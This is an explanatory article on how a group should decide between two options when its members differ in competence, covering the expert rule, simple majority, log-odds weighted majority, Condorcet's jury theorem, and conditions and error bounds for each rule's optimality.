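# Expert rule, weighted majority and simple majority: who should decide when members differ in competence

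## Two options, several judges and three ways to decide

A group often has to choose between two options without knowing which is right, as when a jury decides whether to convict or a medical team decides whether to operate. The members usually differ in how often they judge correctly, and the group needs a rule for turning their opinions into one decision. It can follow its best judge, count every vote equally, or give the better judges' votes more weight. Choosing among these rules is a problem in probability theory and part of the long argument over whether the many or the few should rule. The choice also arises when people consider leaving a decision to one highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) system.

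In a hypothetical panel of five, two members pick the right option nine times in ten and the other three pick it six times in ten. One of the two strongest members could decide alone, since nobody on the panel does better. But the two strongest sometimes disagree, and then the other three members' votes provide useful information. Polling all five brings in that information, but it also lets three weak members who agree outvote two strong ones. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, put the chance of a right decision at 0.900 if one strong member decides, 0.877 if all votes count equally and 0.927 under suitably chosen weights. Those figures depend on several assumptions, some of them strong.

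### The dichotomous choice model

In what economists call a dichotomous choice, a group chooses between two options, one of which is right regardless of what the group chooses. In a trial, for example, the right verdict depends on what the defendant did, not on how the jury votes. Some critics doubt that political questions have a right answer in this sense. Shapley and Grofman suggest instead treating as right the option that a majority of an infinitely large electorate would favour. The mathematics still works under this definition, but accuracy then means matching majority opinion, which is not what most people mean by being right.

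The members also share the same preferences and may differ only in skill. Nitzan (2009), in *Which rule is better*, distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of reconciling conflicting preferences. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, give the example of a firm managed by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. All three want the firm to do well, but they may differ in their ability to judge how to achieve this. The "correct" choice is then the option that best serves the common purpose. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* defines it the same way.

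Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be right, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Because the mistakes are equally bad, the group can compare rules by their probability of reaching the right decision. If a right decision is worth b and a wrong one is worth c, a rule that is right with probability P yields c + P(b − c) on average, so the rule with the highest P also yields the most. Because the options start out equally likely, the votes are the only evidence about which is right; an option that was more likely from the outset would in effect start with an extra vote. Criminal trials do not fit the assumption that the mistakes are equally bad, since most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. In such cases, Shapley and Grofman would require more than a bare majority but keep the voters' relative weights the same.

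A member's competence, written p, is the probability that the member picks the right option. It depends on both the person and the kind of question, so a good judge of scans may be a poor judge of share prices. In the simplest version, p is the same whichever option is right. This excludes a doctor who calls every scan healthy. If half the patients are sick, her overall accuracy is 0.5, but she is right about all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

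Shapley and Grofman say that competence can often be measured from a track record, such as results in multiple-choice examinations or forecasts of whether the price of gold will rise the next day. Where no record exists, they suggest that the experts can rate one another. This seems a weaker basis, because it assumes that people can recognise skill in their colleagues.

The last assumption, and probably the least realistic, is that the members err independently. Given the right answer, one member's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The panel's two strong members are then both wrong in one case in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If both always relied on the same report, and erred exactly when it was faulty, they would both be wrong in one case in ten. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, people whose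 votes have no influence on one another may still share evidence, methods and concepts, which tend to make them right or wrong together.

### The three rules

Under the expert rule, the group always follows its most competent member. If two members tie for most competent, as on the panel of five, the group chooses one of them in advance and follows only that member. Under simple majority rule, every vote counts equally and the option with more votes wins; an odd number of members rules out ties. Under weighted majority rule, each vote has a fixed weight and the option with more total weight wins. Weighted voting is fairly common in practice. Shapley and Grofman mention the United States Electoral College and the International Monetary Fund, although the weights there reflect population or money and are not meant to measure judgement.

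Weighted majority rule includes the other two as special cases. On the panel of five, weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 produce the expert rule, and five weights of 1 produce simple majority rule. The dispute between rule by the best and rule by the many is therefore about how unequal the weights should be. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* treats it this way, with "elitist" and "democratic" rules at the extremes and other weighted rules between them.

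### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result in the field concerns simple majority rule among equals. Suppose that all N members of a group (N odd) have the same competence p and err independently. The majority is right when at least (N + 1)/2 members are right, which happens with probability

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h members out of N. Condorcet's jury theorem is the statement that, if p lies above one half (and below 1), P(N) rises with every pair of members who join and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

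If each member alone is right with probability 0.6, all three members of a group of three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. For a group of eleven, the probability is 0.753. (Shapley and Grofman print that figure for a group of thirteen, for which the formula gives 0.771.) The probability rises much faster with group size when members are better, and reaches 0.993 for thirteen people at 0.8.

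Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that makes the source of the gain visible. Let two people join a group of n = 2m + 1 members. Their votes matter only if the existing members stood one vote apart. If the group was about to err by one vote, two right votes rescue it; if it was about to be right by one vote, two wrong votes spoil the result. The difference between the two probabilities is

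C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

If each member has a 0.6 probability of being right, increasing the group from one member to three raises the probability of a correct majority decision by 0.048. Going from three to five adds 0.035, and going from nine to eleven adds 0.020.

The factor 2p − 1 is negative when p is below one half, so each new pair of members makes the group less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, a group of three is right with probability 0.352, a group of eleven is right with probability 0.247, and a very large group is almost certainly wrong. When p is exactly one half, size makes no difference. Anyone who uses the theorem to recommend a large group therefore needs an argument that its members do better than chance on the question at hand, which they will not if the available evidence misleads nearly all of them.

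The theorem compares a large group with a small one, and all members are equally competent. There is no best member for the majority to beat, so the theorem does not show that a majority outperforms an expert, as people sometimes assume. When competences differ, adding people can reduce accuracy. If one of the strong members of the panel of five decides alone, accuracy is 0.900, but if the other four join and all votes count equally, it drops to 0.877. A large enough group can make up for lower skill. By the formula above, it takes forty-one independent members at 0.6 to overtake a single member at 0.9, though few committees have that many members, let alone that many who err independently. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, also report a general version in which a growing group approaches certainty however unequal its members, provided that their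 average competence is above one half.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems hold the voting rule fixed and vary the size of the group, whereas asking who should decide means comparing different rules for the same group.

### Right on average, optimal, or safe

The "better" rule can mean the one that is right most often on average, the one that is optimal, or the one that does the least damage if the model turns out to be wrong. Results that appear to conflict are often based on different meanings of "better".

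Optimality is the strictest of these standards. Five members choosing between two options can produce thirty-two patterns of votes, and a decision rule assigns an outcome to each. The optimal rule picks, for every pattern, the option that is more probable given those votes. Shteingart and colleagues prove that simple majority rule is optimal when all members are equally competent, with p above one half, and the two options are equally likely to be right before the vote. It may not be optimal when members differ in competence. Suppose a panel has three members with competences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and the best member favours option A while the other two favour B. These votes have probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.112 if A is right and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108 if B is right. Option A is slightly more probable, so the group should follow its best member even against both colleagues, and the expert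 rule is optimal. It is right with probability 0.700, compared with 0.696 for simple majority rule.

For one panel with known competences, the optimal rule is also the rule that is right most often. The two standards differ when competences vary from panel to panel and the group must use one rule for all of them. If nine panels in ten are like the one just described and the tenth has three members at 0.7, whose majority is right with probability 0.784, the expert rule is optimal for nine of the ten. Yet simple majority rule is right more often across all ten, with an average probability of 0.705 against 0.700, because it is only slightly less accurate than the expert rule in the nine panels and much more accurate in the tenth.

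One well-known line of research draws competences at random from a known distribution and calculates each rule's optimality probability, the chance that it is the optimal rule. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that the expert rule is much more likely than majority rule to be optimal, especially in large panels. This finding alone does not show that the expert rule makes fewer mistakes.

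Both standards also take the assumptions as given. For a cautious group, the safest rule depends on which assumption is most likely to fail. The expert rule depends on finding the right person. If the panel of five hands its decision to one of the 0.6 members by mistake, accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.600, while simple majority rule needs no estimate of anybody's competence and stays at 0.877. On this panel, a chance of about one in thirteen of making that mistake is enough to cancel the expert rule's advantage. Majority rule is vulnerable to copying. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group of members at 0.6, each of whom follows a single opinion leader, also at 0.6, with probability 0.2 and otherwise judges alone. The majority is then right with probability 0.6, no more often than the leader alone.

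### From Condorcet to the 1980s

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the jury theorem in 1785 in his *Essai* on majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe the book as a pioneering application of probability to social issues. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, counts 191 pages of preliminary discourse and 304 pages of mainly mathematical argument, and considers the book much cited but little read. He reports that Condorcet insisted throughout that the competence of the voters mattered more than any other structural factor. Condorcet also discussed members who differ in ability, influence one another or vote in bad faith.

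Siméon Denis Poisson modelled the accuracy of criminal juries in 1837, and then interest lapsed for more than a century. Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958 but dismissed the idea that an election has an independent standard of correctness. The name "Condorcet jury theorem" seems to date only from a 1975 article by Grofman, and research on the accuracy of group judgement was reviving in the same decade.

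Much of the early work assumed one vote per person and asked how accuracy depends on group size. Around 1980 several researchers began to ask how much each vote should count. The panel with two members of competence 0.9 and three of competence 0.6 was Grofman's example, and it prompted Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, to derive the best weights in 1979. Nitzan and Paroush, both economists, found the same result independently. Shapley and Grofman later learned that specialists in pattern recognition and automata theory had proved it first, without considering committees or voters. In every version, a vote's weight depends only on the voter's competence, p, through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

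## How much weight each vote should get

A vote for an option is evidence that the option is right. Its strength depends on how much more often the member votes for the option when it is right than when it is wrong. The ratio of these frequencies is 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one, for a member with competence 0.9, but only three to two for a member with competence 0.6. The ratios of independent votes multiply. Using their logarithms as weights turns the product into a sum, so the group can add up the weights on each side and compare the totals.

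### Deriving the log-odds rule

Suppose that some members have voted for option A and the rest for option B. If A is right, all of A's supporters judged correctly and all of B's supporters erred. Under independence, the probability of this pattern of votes is

P(votes | A right) = ∏ pᵢ (over A's supporters) × ∏ (1 − pⱼ) (over B's supporters).

If B is right, it was A's supporters who erred, and the probability is

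P(votes | B right) = ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (over A's supporters) × ∏ pⱼ (over B's supporters).

The two options were equally likely before the vote, so A is now more probable than B exactly when the first probability exceeds the second. Dividing both by the product of 1 − p over all members turns this condition into

∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) (over A's supporters) > ∏ pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) (over B's supporters),

and taking logarithms gives

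Σ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] (over A's supporters) > Σ ln[pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)] (over B's supporters).

This is weighted majority rule with each member's log-odds as the weight. It picks the more probable option for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often, even one with vetoes or special treatment of unanimous votes. On the earlier panel with competences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the best member's weight of 0.847 exceeds the other two members' combined weight of 0.811, which agrees with the direct comparison of 0.112 and 0.108.

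In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2018) note that the rule from Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* and from Shapley and Grofman is what machine-learning researchers call naive Bayes. They also note that it follows easily from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to test one hypothesis against another.

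The weights in Shapley and Grofman's original article are smaller than those given here because they are base-10 logarithms, although the article labels them "ln", for the natural logarithm.

| Competence | Weight as printed (base 10) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0872 | 0.2007 |
| 0.60 | 0.1761 | 0.4055 |
| 0.65 | 0.2689 | 0.6190 |
| 0.70 | 0.3680 | 0.8473 |
| 0.90 | 0.9542 | 2.1972 |

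The slip does not affect their conclusions. A natural logarithm is about 2.303 times the base-10 logarithm of the same number, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision. The slip would matter if someone combined the printed weights with a natural logarithm from another source, such as the correction for unequal starting odds described below.

### Why weak members help

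On the panel with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the two strongest members have a combined weight of 4.394, and the other three have 1.216. When the two strongest agree, they win. When they disagree, their votes cancel and the majority of the other three decides. The two strongest are both right with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18, and the majority of three members at 0.6 is right with probability 0.648. The panel is therefore right with probability

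0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

When the two strong members disagree, the expert rule follows one of them, who is right half the time. This adds 0.090 to the group's accuracy. Letting the three weaker members decide the same cases adds 0.117. They know less than either strong member, but the strong members' votes cancel out, and the weaker members' votes still give some information about the right answer.

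Simple majority rule differs from the log-odds rule only when the two strongest members agree and all three others oppose them. The probability that this split occurs and the strong pair is right is 0.81 × 0.4³ = 0.052, and the probability that it occurs and the pair is wrong is 0.01 × 0.6³ = 0.002. Simple majority rule sides with the three, so the group loses 24 correct decisions for every mistake it avoids, and its accuracy drops to 0.877.

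Whether an extra member helps depends on who else is on the panel. Adding a second member at 0.9 to the first does not improve accuracy, because the two either agree or tie. Adding only the three members at 0.6 to the first doesn't help either, because the first member's vote outweighs theirs combined. But two members at 0.9 and one at 0.6 are right with probability 0.918, and adding the other two members at 0.6 raises this to 0.927. As long as the group knows everyone's competence and weights the votes accordingly, a new independent member can never reduce its accuracy, whereas one can under simple majority rule.

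### Properties of the weights

Shapley and Grofman find it counterintuitive that a member's weight does not depend on how competent the other members are. The member's influence does depend on them. A member at 0.6 always has a weight of 0.405, which can decide the outcome on the panel of five but never does on a panel of three whose other members are at 0.9 and 0.6.

The weight also rises faster than competence. One vote from a member with competence 0.9 is worth about 5.4 votes at 0.6, so it takes six members at 0.6 voting together to outweigh it. A vote at 0.99 is worth about 11.3 votes at 0.6. The weight grows without limit as competence approaches 1, so a member who never erred would outvote any number of fallible colleagues.

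A panel seldom needs the exact weights, because its decisions depend only on which sets of members can win together, and many different weights produce the same winning sets. For the panel of five, Shapley and Grofman list several that do, including 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each of the others, or 0.47 and 0.02. Giving each strong member two votes and everybody else one works just as well. This scheme remains optimal if the three weaker members have any common competence between 0.5 and 0.81, so a group that knows its members' competences only roughly may still be using the optimal rule.

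A small change in one member's competence can abruptly change the optimal rule. Shapley and Grofman compare a panel with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, where the best member should decide, with a panel at 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70, where simple majority rule is optimal. Between the two panels, the first member's weight rises smoothly from 0.201 to 0.619. The optimal rule switches when that member's competence reaches about 0.609, above which the first two members' combined weight exceeds the third's. The log-odds are still the only weights, apart from a common scaling factor, that an organisation can assign to each person once and use on every panel that person joins.

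A member who decides by tossing a coin has a weight of zero, and a member with competence below one half has a negative weight. At 0.4 the weight is −0.405, so the group should count this member's vote for A as a vote for B from someone with competence 0.6. A member who is wrong nine times in ten is as useful as one who is right nine times in ten, if the group knows how often each is right. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, describes this as strong discrimination by competence. The rule aims only at correct decisions and does not consider any claim members may have to an equal say.

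### Equal competences and the margin of victory

When all members have the same competence p, above one half, every vote has the same weight and each vote for A cancels one for B. Only the margin d remains, the number of votes by which the majority leads. Those d votes multiply the odds in favour of the majority's option by (p/(1 − p))^d, so once the votes are in, the majority is right with probability

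1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

Condorcet already had this formula. It gives the majority's chance of being right once the votes are known, whereas his jury theorem gives that chance before anyone has voted. If eleven members are each right with probability 0.6, the majority's chance of being right is 0.753 before the vote. It falls to 0.6, the same as a single member's, if they split six to five, and rises to 0.989 if they are unanimous.

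The formula uses the margin between the two sides, not the size of the group or the majority's share of the vote. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury of twelve that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of a thousand that splits 507 to 493. The larger jury's verdict is more likely to be correct because its margin is fourteen votes, while the smaller jury's is twelve. If each juror has a 0.6 probability of being right, the probability that the verdict is correct is 0.997 for the larger jury and 0.992 for the smaller one.

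In practice, there would be good reason to doubt this. Of a thousand independent jurors at 0.6, about 600 should vote correctly, give or take 15 or so. A split of 507 to 493 is about six standard deviations from that. Before trusting the verdict, anyone who saw such a split should suspect that the jurors were less competent than assumed or did not err independently. The formula makes no allowance for this doubt because it takes competence as known.

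### Unequal starting odds and unequal costs

So far both options have been equally likely from the outset and both mistakes equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop both assumptions. Let a be the probability before the vote that A is right. Let G_A be what the group gains by choosing correctly instead of incorrectly when A is right, and G_B the corresponding gain when B is right. The group does best on average to choose A when

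a × G_A × P(votes | A right) > (1 − a) × G_B × P(votes | B right).

Taking logarithms as before gives the condition

(weight for A) − (weight for B) + ln[a/(1 − a)] + ln(G_A/G_B) > 0.

The weights are still the members' log-odds. The starting odds and how bad each kind of mistake would be each add a fixed term, which changes how far ahead in weight an option must be to win. If A has a probability of 0.8 before the vote, the starting odds add 1.386 to A's side, the same as an extra member with competence 0.8 who always votes for A. On the panel of five, the three weaker members have a combined weight of only 1.216, so if the two strongest members disagree, the group should now choose A whatever the others think.

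The relative harm of the two possible errors works in the same way. Suppose the panel is a jury, guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and convicting an innocent person is twice as bad as freeing a guilty one. Conviction then requires a lead of ln 2 = 0.693. If the two strongest jurors disagree, a two-to-one vote for guilt among the other three gives a lead of only 0.405, so the jury should acquit. If all three vote for guilt, it should convict. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, the required lead rises to 2.303, and the jury should convict only when both of its strongest members vote for guilt.

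The two terms can also cancel. If guilt starts out twice as likely as innocence and a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury only has to compare the total weights. Nitzan and Paroush show that the starting odds and the relative harm of the two errors can also outweigh all the members together, so there is no point in consulting them. If both errors are equally bad, this happens on the panel of five when one option starts out more than about 273 times as likely as the other.

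A low starting probability of guilt makes a large difference in criminal trials. List suggests that this probability might be that of a randomly chosen member of the population, which is typically low. If it is one in a hundred, a unanimous guilty vote by twelve jurors, each with a 0.6 probability of being right, raises the probability of guilt to only 0.57.

When members are equally competent, the necessary lead in weight becomes a lead in votes. *Are qualified majority rules special?* derives the best special majority, such as two thirds, from the members' ability, the size of the group and any initial bias in favour of the status quo. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal and each juror's competence is 0.6, conviction needs a lead of at least six votes. That is nine to three on a jury of twelve, 53 to 47 on a jury of a hundred and 503 to 497 on a jury of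 a thousand. List concludes that a group which uses special majorities for accuracy should fix the margin in votes, because a fixed proportion requires stronger evidence as the group grows. This conclusion assumes that competence is the same whichever option is right.

*The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the result to members whose competence differs between the two options. Suppose a juror votes to convict 60 per cent of guilty defendants and to acquit 80 per cent of innocent ones. This juror's vote has a weight of ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.099 when it is for guilt and ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.693 when it is for innocence. The vote for guilt is stronger evidence because the juror seldom convicts the innocent. When two such jurors disagree, their votes together multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5 instead of cancelling out.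 The size of the jury therefore matters even when the margin is fixed. List shows that, for a given margin, the probability of guilt approaches 1 as a jury of this kind grows, and approaches 0 if the jurors are instead better at recognising guilt than innocence.

### From votes to stated beliefs

Dietrich shows that a group can agree on the weights even if it cannot agree on the starting odds or on how bad each mistake would be. He assumes only that if the group chooses an option on one set of votes, it also chooses that option on any other set that makes the option at least as probable. Under independence, every rule that meets this condition is a weighted vote, and these rules differ only in the lead they require. A member who is equally competent on both options gets the usual log-odds weight.

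His second extension replaces votes with stated degrees of belief. Each member reports a probability x that A is right, and the group adds up ln[x/(1 − x)] over all members. If the starting odds are even and the two possible errors are equally serious, the group chooses A when the sum is positive. The formula resembles the one for votes, but the group no longer needs to know anybody's competence. It also takes into account how sure each member is of the particular case, which a vote would hide. A member who is right nine times in ten may be only 55 per cent sure of a given case. If a group contains both ordinary voters and experts who state their beliefs, it can add the two kinds of weight together.

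Dietrich assumes that members' reports are calibrated, rather than that their competence is known. If a member reports 70 per cent confidence that A is right, then the probability that A is right, given only that report and the group's shared information, must be 0.7. People who exaggerate their confidence, lie or report a number at random fail this condition. Dietrich defends it for sincere members who start from the shared information and update correctly on what they know privately. Calibration is a demanding assumption, but a group can check it against past reports.

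When the starting odds are uneven, the group must count them only once. Suppose all three members of a panel start with a probability of 0.8 for A, each receives some private evidence, and each then reports 0.7. Each report is lower than 0.8, so each member has seen evidence for B. All three reports include the starting odds, so the group must add up the reports' log-odds and subtract the starting log-odds twice. The reports add up to 2.542 and the amount to subtract is 2 × 1.386 = 2.773, so the result is negative. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the group should choose B, even though every member thinks A is more likely.

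### How accurate the optimal rule can be

For a small panel, anyone can calculate the optimal rule's accuracy by listing all patterns of votes, but forty members produce about a trillion patterns. Berend and Kontorovich therefore look for a quantity that is easy to calculate and still controls the probability of error. They call it the committee potential:

Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) × ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)], summed over all members.

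On average, the right option leads the wrong one by a weight equal to twice the potential. A member who is right with probability 0.9 adds 0.879 to the potential and a member who is right with probability 0.6 adds 0.041, so it takes about twenty-two members at 0.6 to match one at 0.9. This ratio is larger than the 5.4 ratio between their weights because a stronger member both has more weight and votes for the right option more often.

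Berend and Kontorovich prove that the optimal rule's probability of error lies between two limits:

3 / (4[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]) ≤ probability of error ≤ exp(−Φ/2).

The lower limit holds because a lead of L in weight makes the leading option e^L times as likely to be right as the other. At least three quarters of the time, the right option's lead is within 4√Φ of its average, 2Φ. In those cases the odds are at most exp(2Φ + 4√Φ) to one, so some risk of error remains.

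The error therefore approaches zero in a growing group only if the potential grows without limit. If each new member's advantage over a coin-tosser shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the potential stays finite and the group's accuracy does not approach certainty, however many people join.

For the panel of five, Φ is 1.879. The limits put the probability of error between 0.00007 and 0.391, while the true value is 0.073. Such a wide range is of little use here, since one strong member alone errs with probability 0.1. Kontorovich and Avital (2024), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, give tighter limits. They build on the fact that, for each pattern of votes, the optimal rule errs with the smaller of two probabilities, and the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product. With even starting odds, the upper limit is

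½ × ∏ 2√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

which comes to 0.169 for the panel. Manino and colleagues had already proved this upper limit in 2019. Kontorovich and Avital's lower limit multiplies it by exp(−½√Σwᵢ²), where wᵢ is a member's log-odds, and comes to 0.034. The panel's accuracy must therefore lie between 0.831 and 0.966.

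## When the most competent member should decide alone

The most competent member should decide alone when that member's vote outweighs all the others combined, with each vote weighted by the member's log-odds of being correct. The case against following the best member is strongest when everyone else disagrees. If the group should follow the best member even then, it should always do so, because each colleague who agrees adds to the evidence for the best member's option.

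### The exact condition

Number the members from most to least competent, and suppose that each of them does better than a coin-tosser. In terms of odds, the expert rule is optimal exactly when

p₁/(1 − p₁) > p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ).

This condition first appeared in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. It explains why the optimal rule differs between the two panels of three that Shapley and Grofman compare. When the members' competences are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, the best member's odds of 2.33 exceed the product of the other two members' odds, 1.50 × 1.22 = 1.83. The expert rule is right with probability 0.700, against 0.673 for simple majority rule. If the third member's competence is 0.65 instead, the product rises to 1.50 × 1.86 = 2.79, which exceeds 2.33, and simple majority rule is better, with a probability of 0.719 against 0.700.

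On a panel of three, the two rules give different answers only when both colleagues oppose the best member. In the first trio, the best member is right and both colleagues are wrong in 12.6 per cent of decisions, and the reverse is true in 9.9 per cent. In the second trio, the figures are 9.8 and 11.7 per cent. No third rule can be optimal for three members who all do better than chance, because every set of weights that avoids ties produces the same decisions as one of these two rules. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 give simple majority rule, since any two members outvote the third, and weights of 6, 3 and 2 give the expert rule, since the best member outvotes the other two combined.

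The condition becomes harder to meet as the panel grows, because each new member who does better than chance multiplies the right-hand side by a number above one. If a second member is as competent as the first, the condition fails as soon as any other member does better than chance.

The condition for letting the best member decide alone is also harder to meet when one option is more likely at the outset or one error is worse than the other. Nitzan and Paroush show that the best member's log-odds of being right must then exceed the others' combined log-odds plus a fixed term for these asymmetries. If the options are symmetric, an expert who is right 90% of the time should decide alone on a panel with up to five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the limit is three colleagues. With four, the group should acquit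 if the expert votes to convict and all the colleagues vote to acquit.

A similar test shows when a few stronger members should decide without the rest. The weakest members can never change the outcome if their combined weight is below the smallest lead that the stronger members' votes can produce. Three members at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 have weights of 0.847, 0.619 and 0.405. Their closest split is the first member against the other two, which leaves a lead of 0.177. Two other members at 0.52 have a combined weight of only 0.160, so leaving them out never changes the panel's decision.

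Many groups use simple majority rule whatever their members' competences, so their practical question is whom to admit. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *Are Two Better than One*, prove that adding two members to an odd-sized group makes its majority more accurate whenever the sum of their log-odds exceeds the log-odds of the most competent existing member. If the existing members are all at 0.7, adding one member at 0.6 and one at 0.65 helps whatever the group's size, although it lowers the average competence. The accuracy of a group of three, for example, rises from 0.784 to 0.796. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, unless the existing group is a single person. It is then both, and is the same as the condition for simple majority rule to beat the expert in a group of three.

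### How many dissenters it takes to overrule an expert

If the dissenters are equally competent and unanimous, the number needed to outweigh the expert is the smallest k for which one dissenter's odds of being correct, raised to the power k, exceed the expert's odds.

| Expert's competence | Dissenters at 0.6 | Dissenters at 0.7 | Dissenters at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
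| 0.999 | 18 | 9 | 5 |

Each time the expert's error rate falls by a factor of ten, the expert's odds of being right rise about tenfold, and it takes roughly six more dissenters who are each right with probability 0.6 to match them. An expert who errs once in a thousand decisions should still give way to eighteen people who err four times in ten, provided that they err independently and all agree. If equally competent colleagues of the dissenters side with the expert, each cancels one dissenter, so the dissenters must outnumber the expert's supporters by eighteen.

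Such unanimity is rare. When an expert with competence 0.99 sits with twelve members of competence 0.6, all twelve oppose the expert and are right in about 22 decisions per million, and oppose the expert and are wrong in about 17. The expert rule is therefore not optimal for this panel, but the optimal rule prevents only about five more mistakes per million decisions. With an expert at 0.9 and six colleagues at 0.6, it prevents about one per thousand. The condition for the expert rule determines only whether the others should ever overrule the expert, so a panel can fail it and still lose little by always following the expert.

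### Rules between the two extremes

*Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* (Gradstein and Nitzan, 1986) examines two families of rules that lie between the expert rule and simple majority rule. A restricted majority rule gives one vote to each of the k most competent members, where k is odd, and none to the rest. It is the expert rule when k = 1 and simple majority rule when k is the size of the whole group. A balanced expert rule also gives votes only to the k most competent members, but the best member has k − 2 votes and the others have one each. The best member is then overruled only if all the others with votes disagree. When k = 3, the two rules are the same because each of the three members has one vote.

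A restricted majority rule is optimal when its weakest possible majority, such as the second- and third-best of three voters, outweighs everyone else, including the members without a vote. A balanced expert rule is optimal when the colleagues with a say together outweigh the best member plus everyone without a vote, and the best member plus the weakest colleague with a say outweigh all the others.

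Suppose a panel's five members have competences of 0.85, 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55, which give them weights of 1.735, 0.847, 0.847, 0.619 and 0.201. The group should follow its best member unless the next three all disagree, and it should ignore the fifth. This is because the second, third and fourth members together outweigh the first and fifth by 2.314 to 1.935, but the first and fourth outweigh the rest by 2.354 to 1.895. The second, third and fourth members rightly overrule the best member in 4.8 per cent of decisions and wrongly in 2.7 per cent, so accuracy rises from 0.850 under the expert rule to 0.871. A majority of the best three members has an accuracy of 0.847, and simple majority rule 0.829.

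Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir (2008), in *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules*, compared rules within each family by their accuracy. Among balanced expert rules, accuracy falls steadily as k moves away from its best value in either direction, so a group that tries successive values of k can stop once accuracy begins to drop.

Restricted majority rules, which let only the most competent members vote, are less predictable. Whatever the size of the panel, the best three members beat the best one exactly when the product of the second and third members' odds of being right exceeds the first member's odds. This condition does not determine whether five would beat three, or seven would beat five. Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir prove that every possible ranking of these rules occurs for some set of competences. A group can therefore lose accuracy by going from one voter to three, then gain accuracy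 by adding more.

### How often each rule is optimal

All these tests require knowing each member's competence. If a group knows only how its members rank and how skill varies in the population they come from, it can instead compare how likely each rule is to be optimal for a panel drawn from that population. Apart from ties, exactly one rule is optimal for each panel, so the probabilities of all the candidate rules add up to one.

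The simplest assumption is that competence is uniformly distributed between one half and one, so that a member is as likely to be near 0.55 as near 0.95. In simulations that Berend and Sapir report in *Between the expert and majority rules*, the expert rule is then optimal for three members with probability 0.675, and simple majority rule with probability 0.325. For four members, the expert rule is optimal with probability 0.373. For five members, seven rules could be optimal. The table also gives their probabilities when the log-odds, rather than the competences, follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare.

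| Votes, from best to weakest member | How the group decides | Uniform competence | Exponential log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Follows the best member (expert rule) | 0.199 | 0.312 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Follows the best member unless all four others object | 0.107 | 0.104 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Follows the best member unless the next three all object | 0.229 | 0.208 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | Follows the best member if the second, the third or both of the weakest agree | 0.194 | 0.157 |
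| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Follows the majority of the best three | 0.175 | 0.157 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | Follows the best two if they agree, otherwise the majority of the rest | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Follows the majority of all five (simple majority rule) | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Simple majority rule is the least likely to be optimal in both columns. The balanced expert rule with votes of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 is the most likely when competence is uniformly distributed, and the expert rule is the most likely when log-odds are exponentially distributed. However, no rule is optimal for as many as a third of panels. The number of candidate rules also grows quickly, to 21 for six members, 135 for seven and 172,958 for nine, so the probability that any one rule is optimal must usually become small.

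For exponential log-odds, Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, gives a short proof that the expert rule's probability for n members is

n/2^(n − 1).

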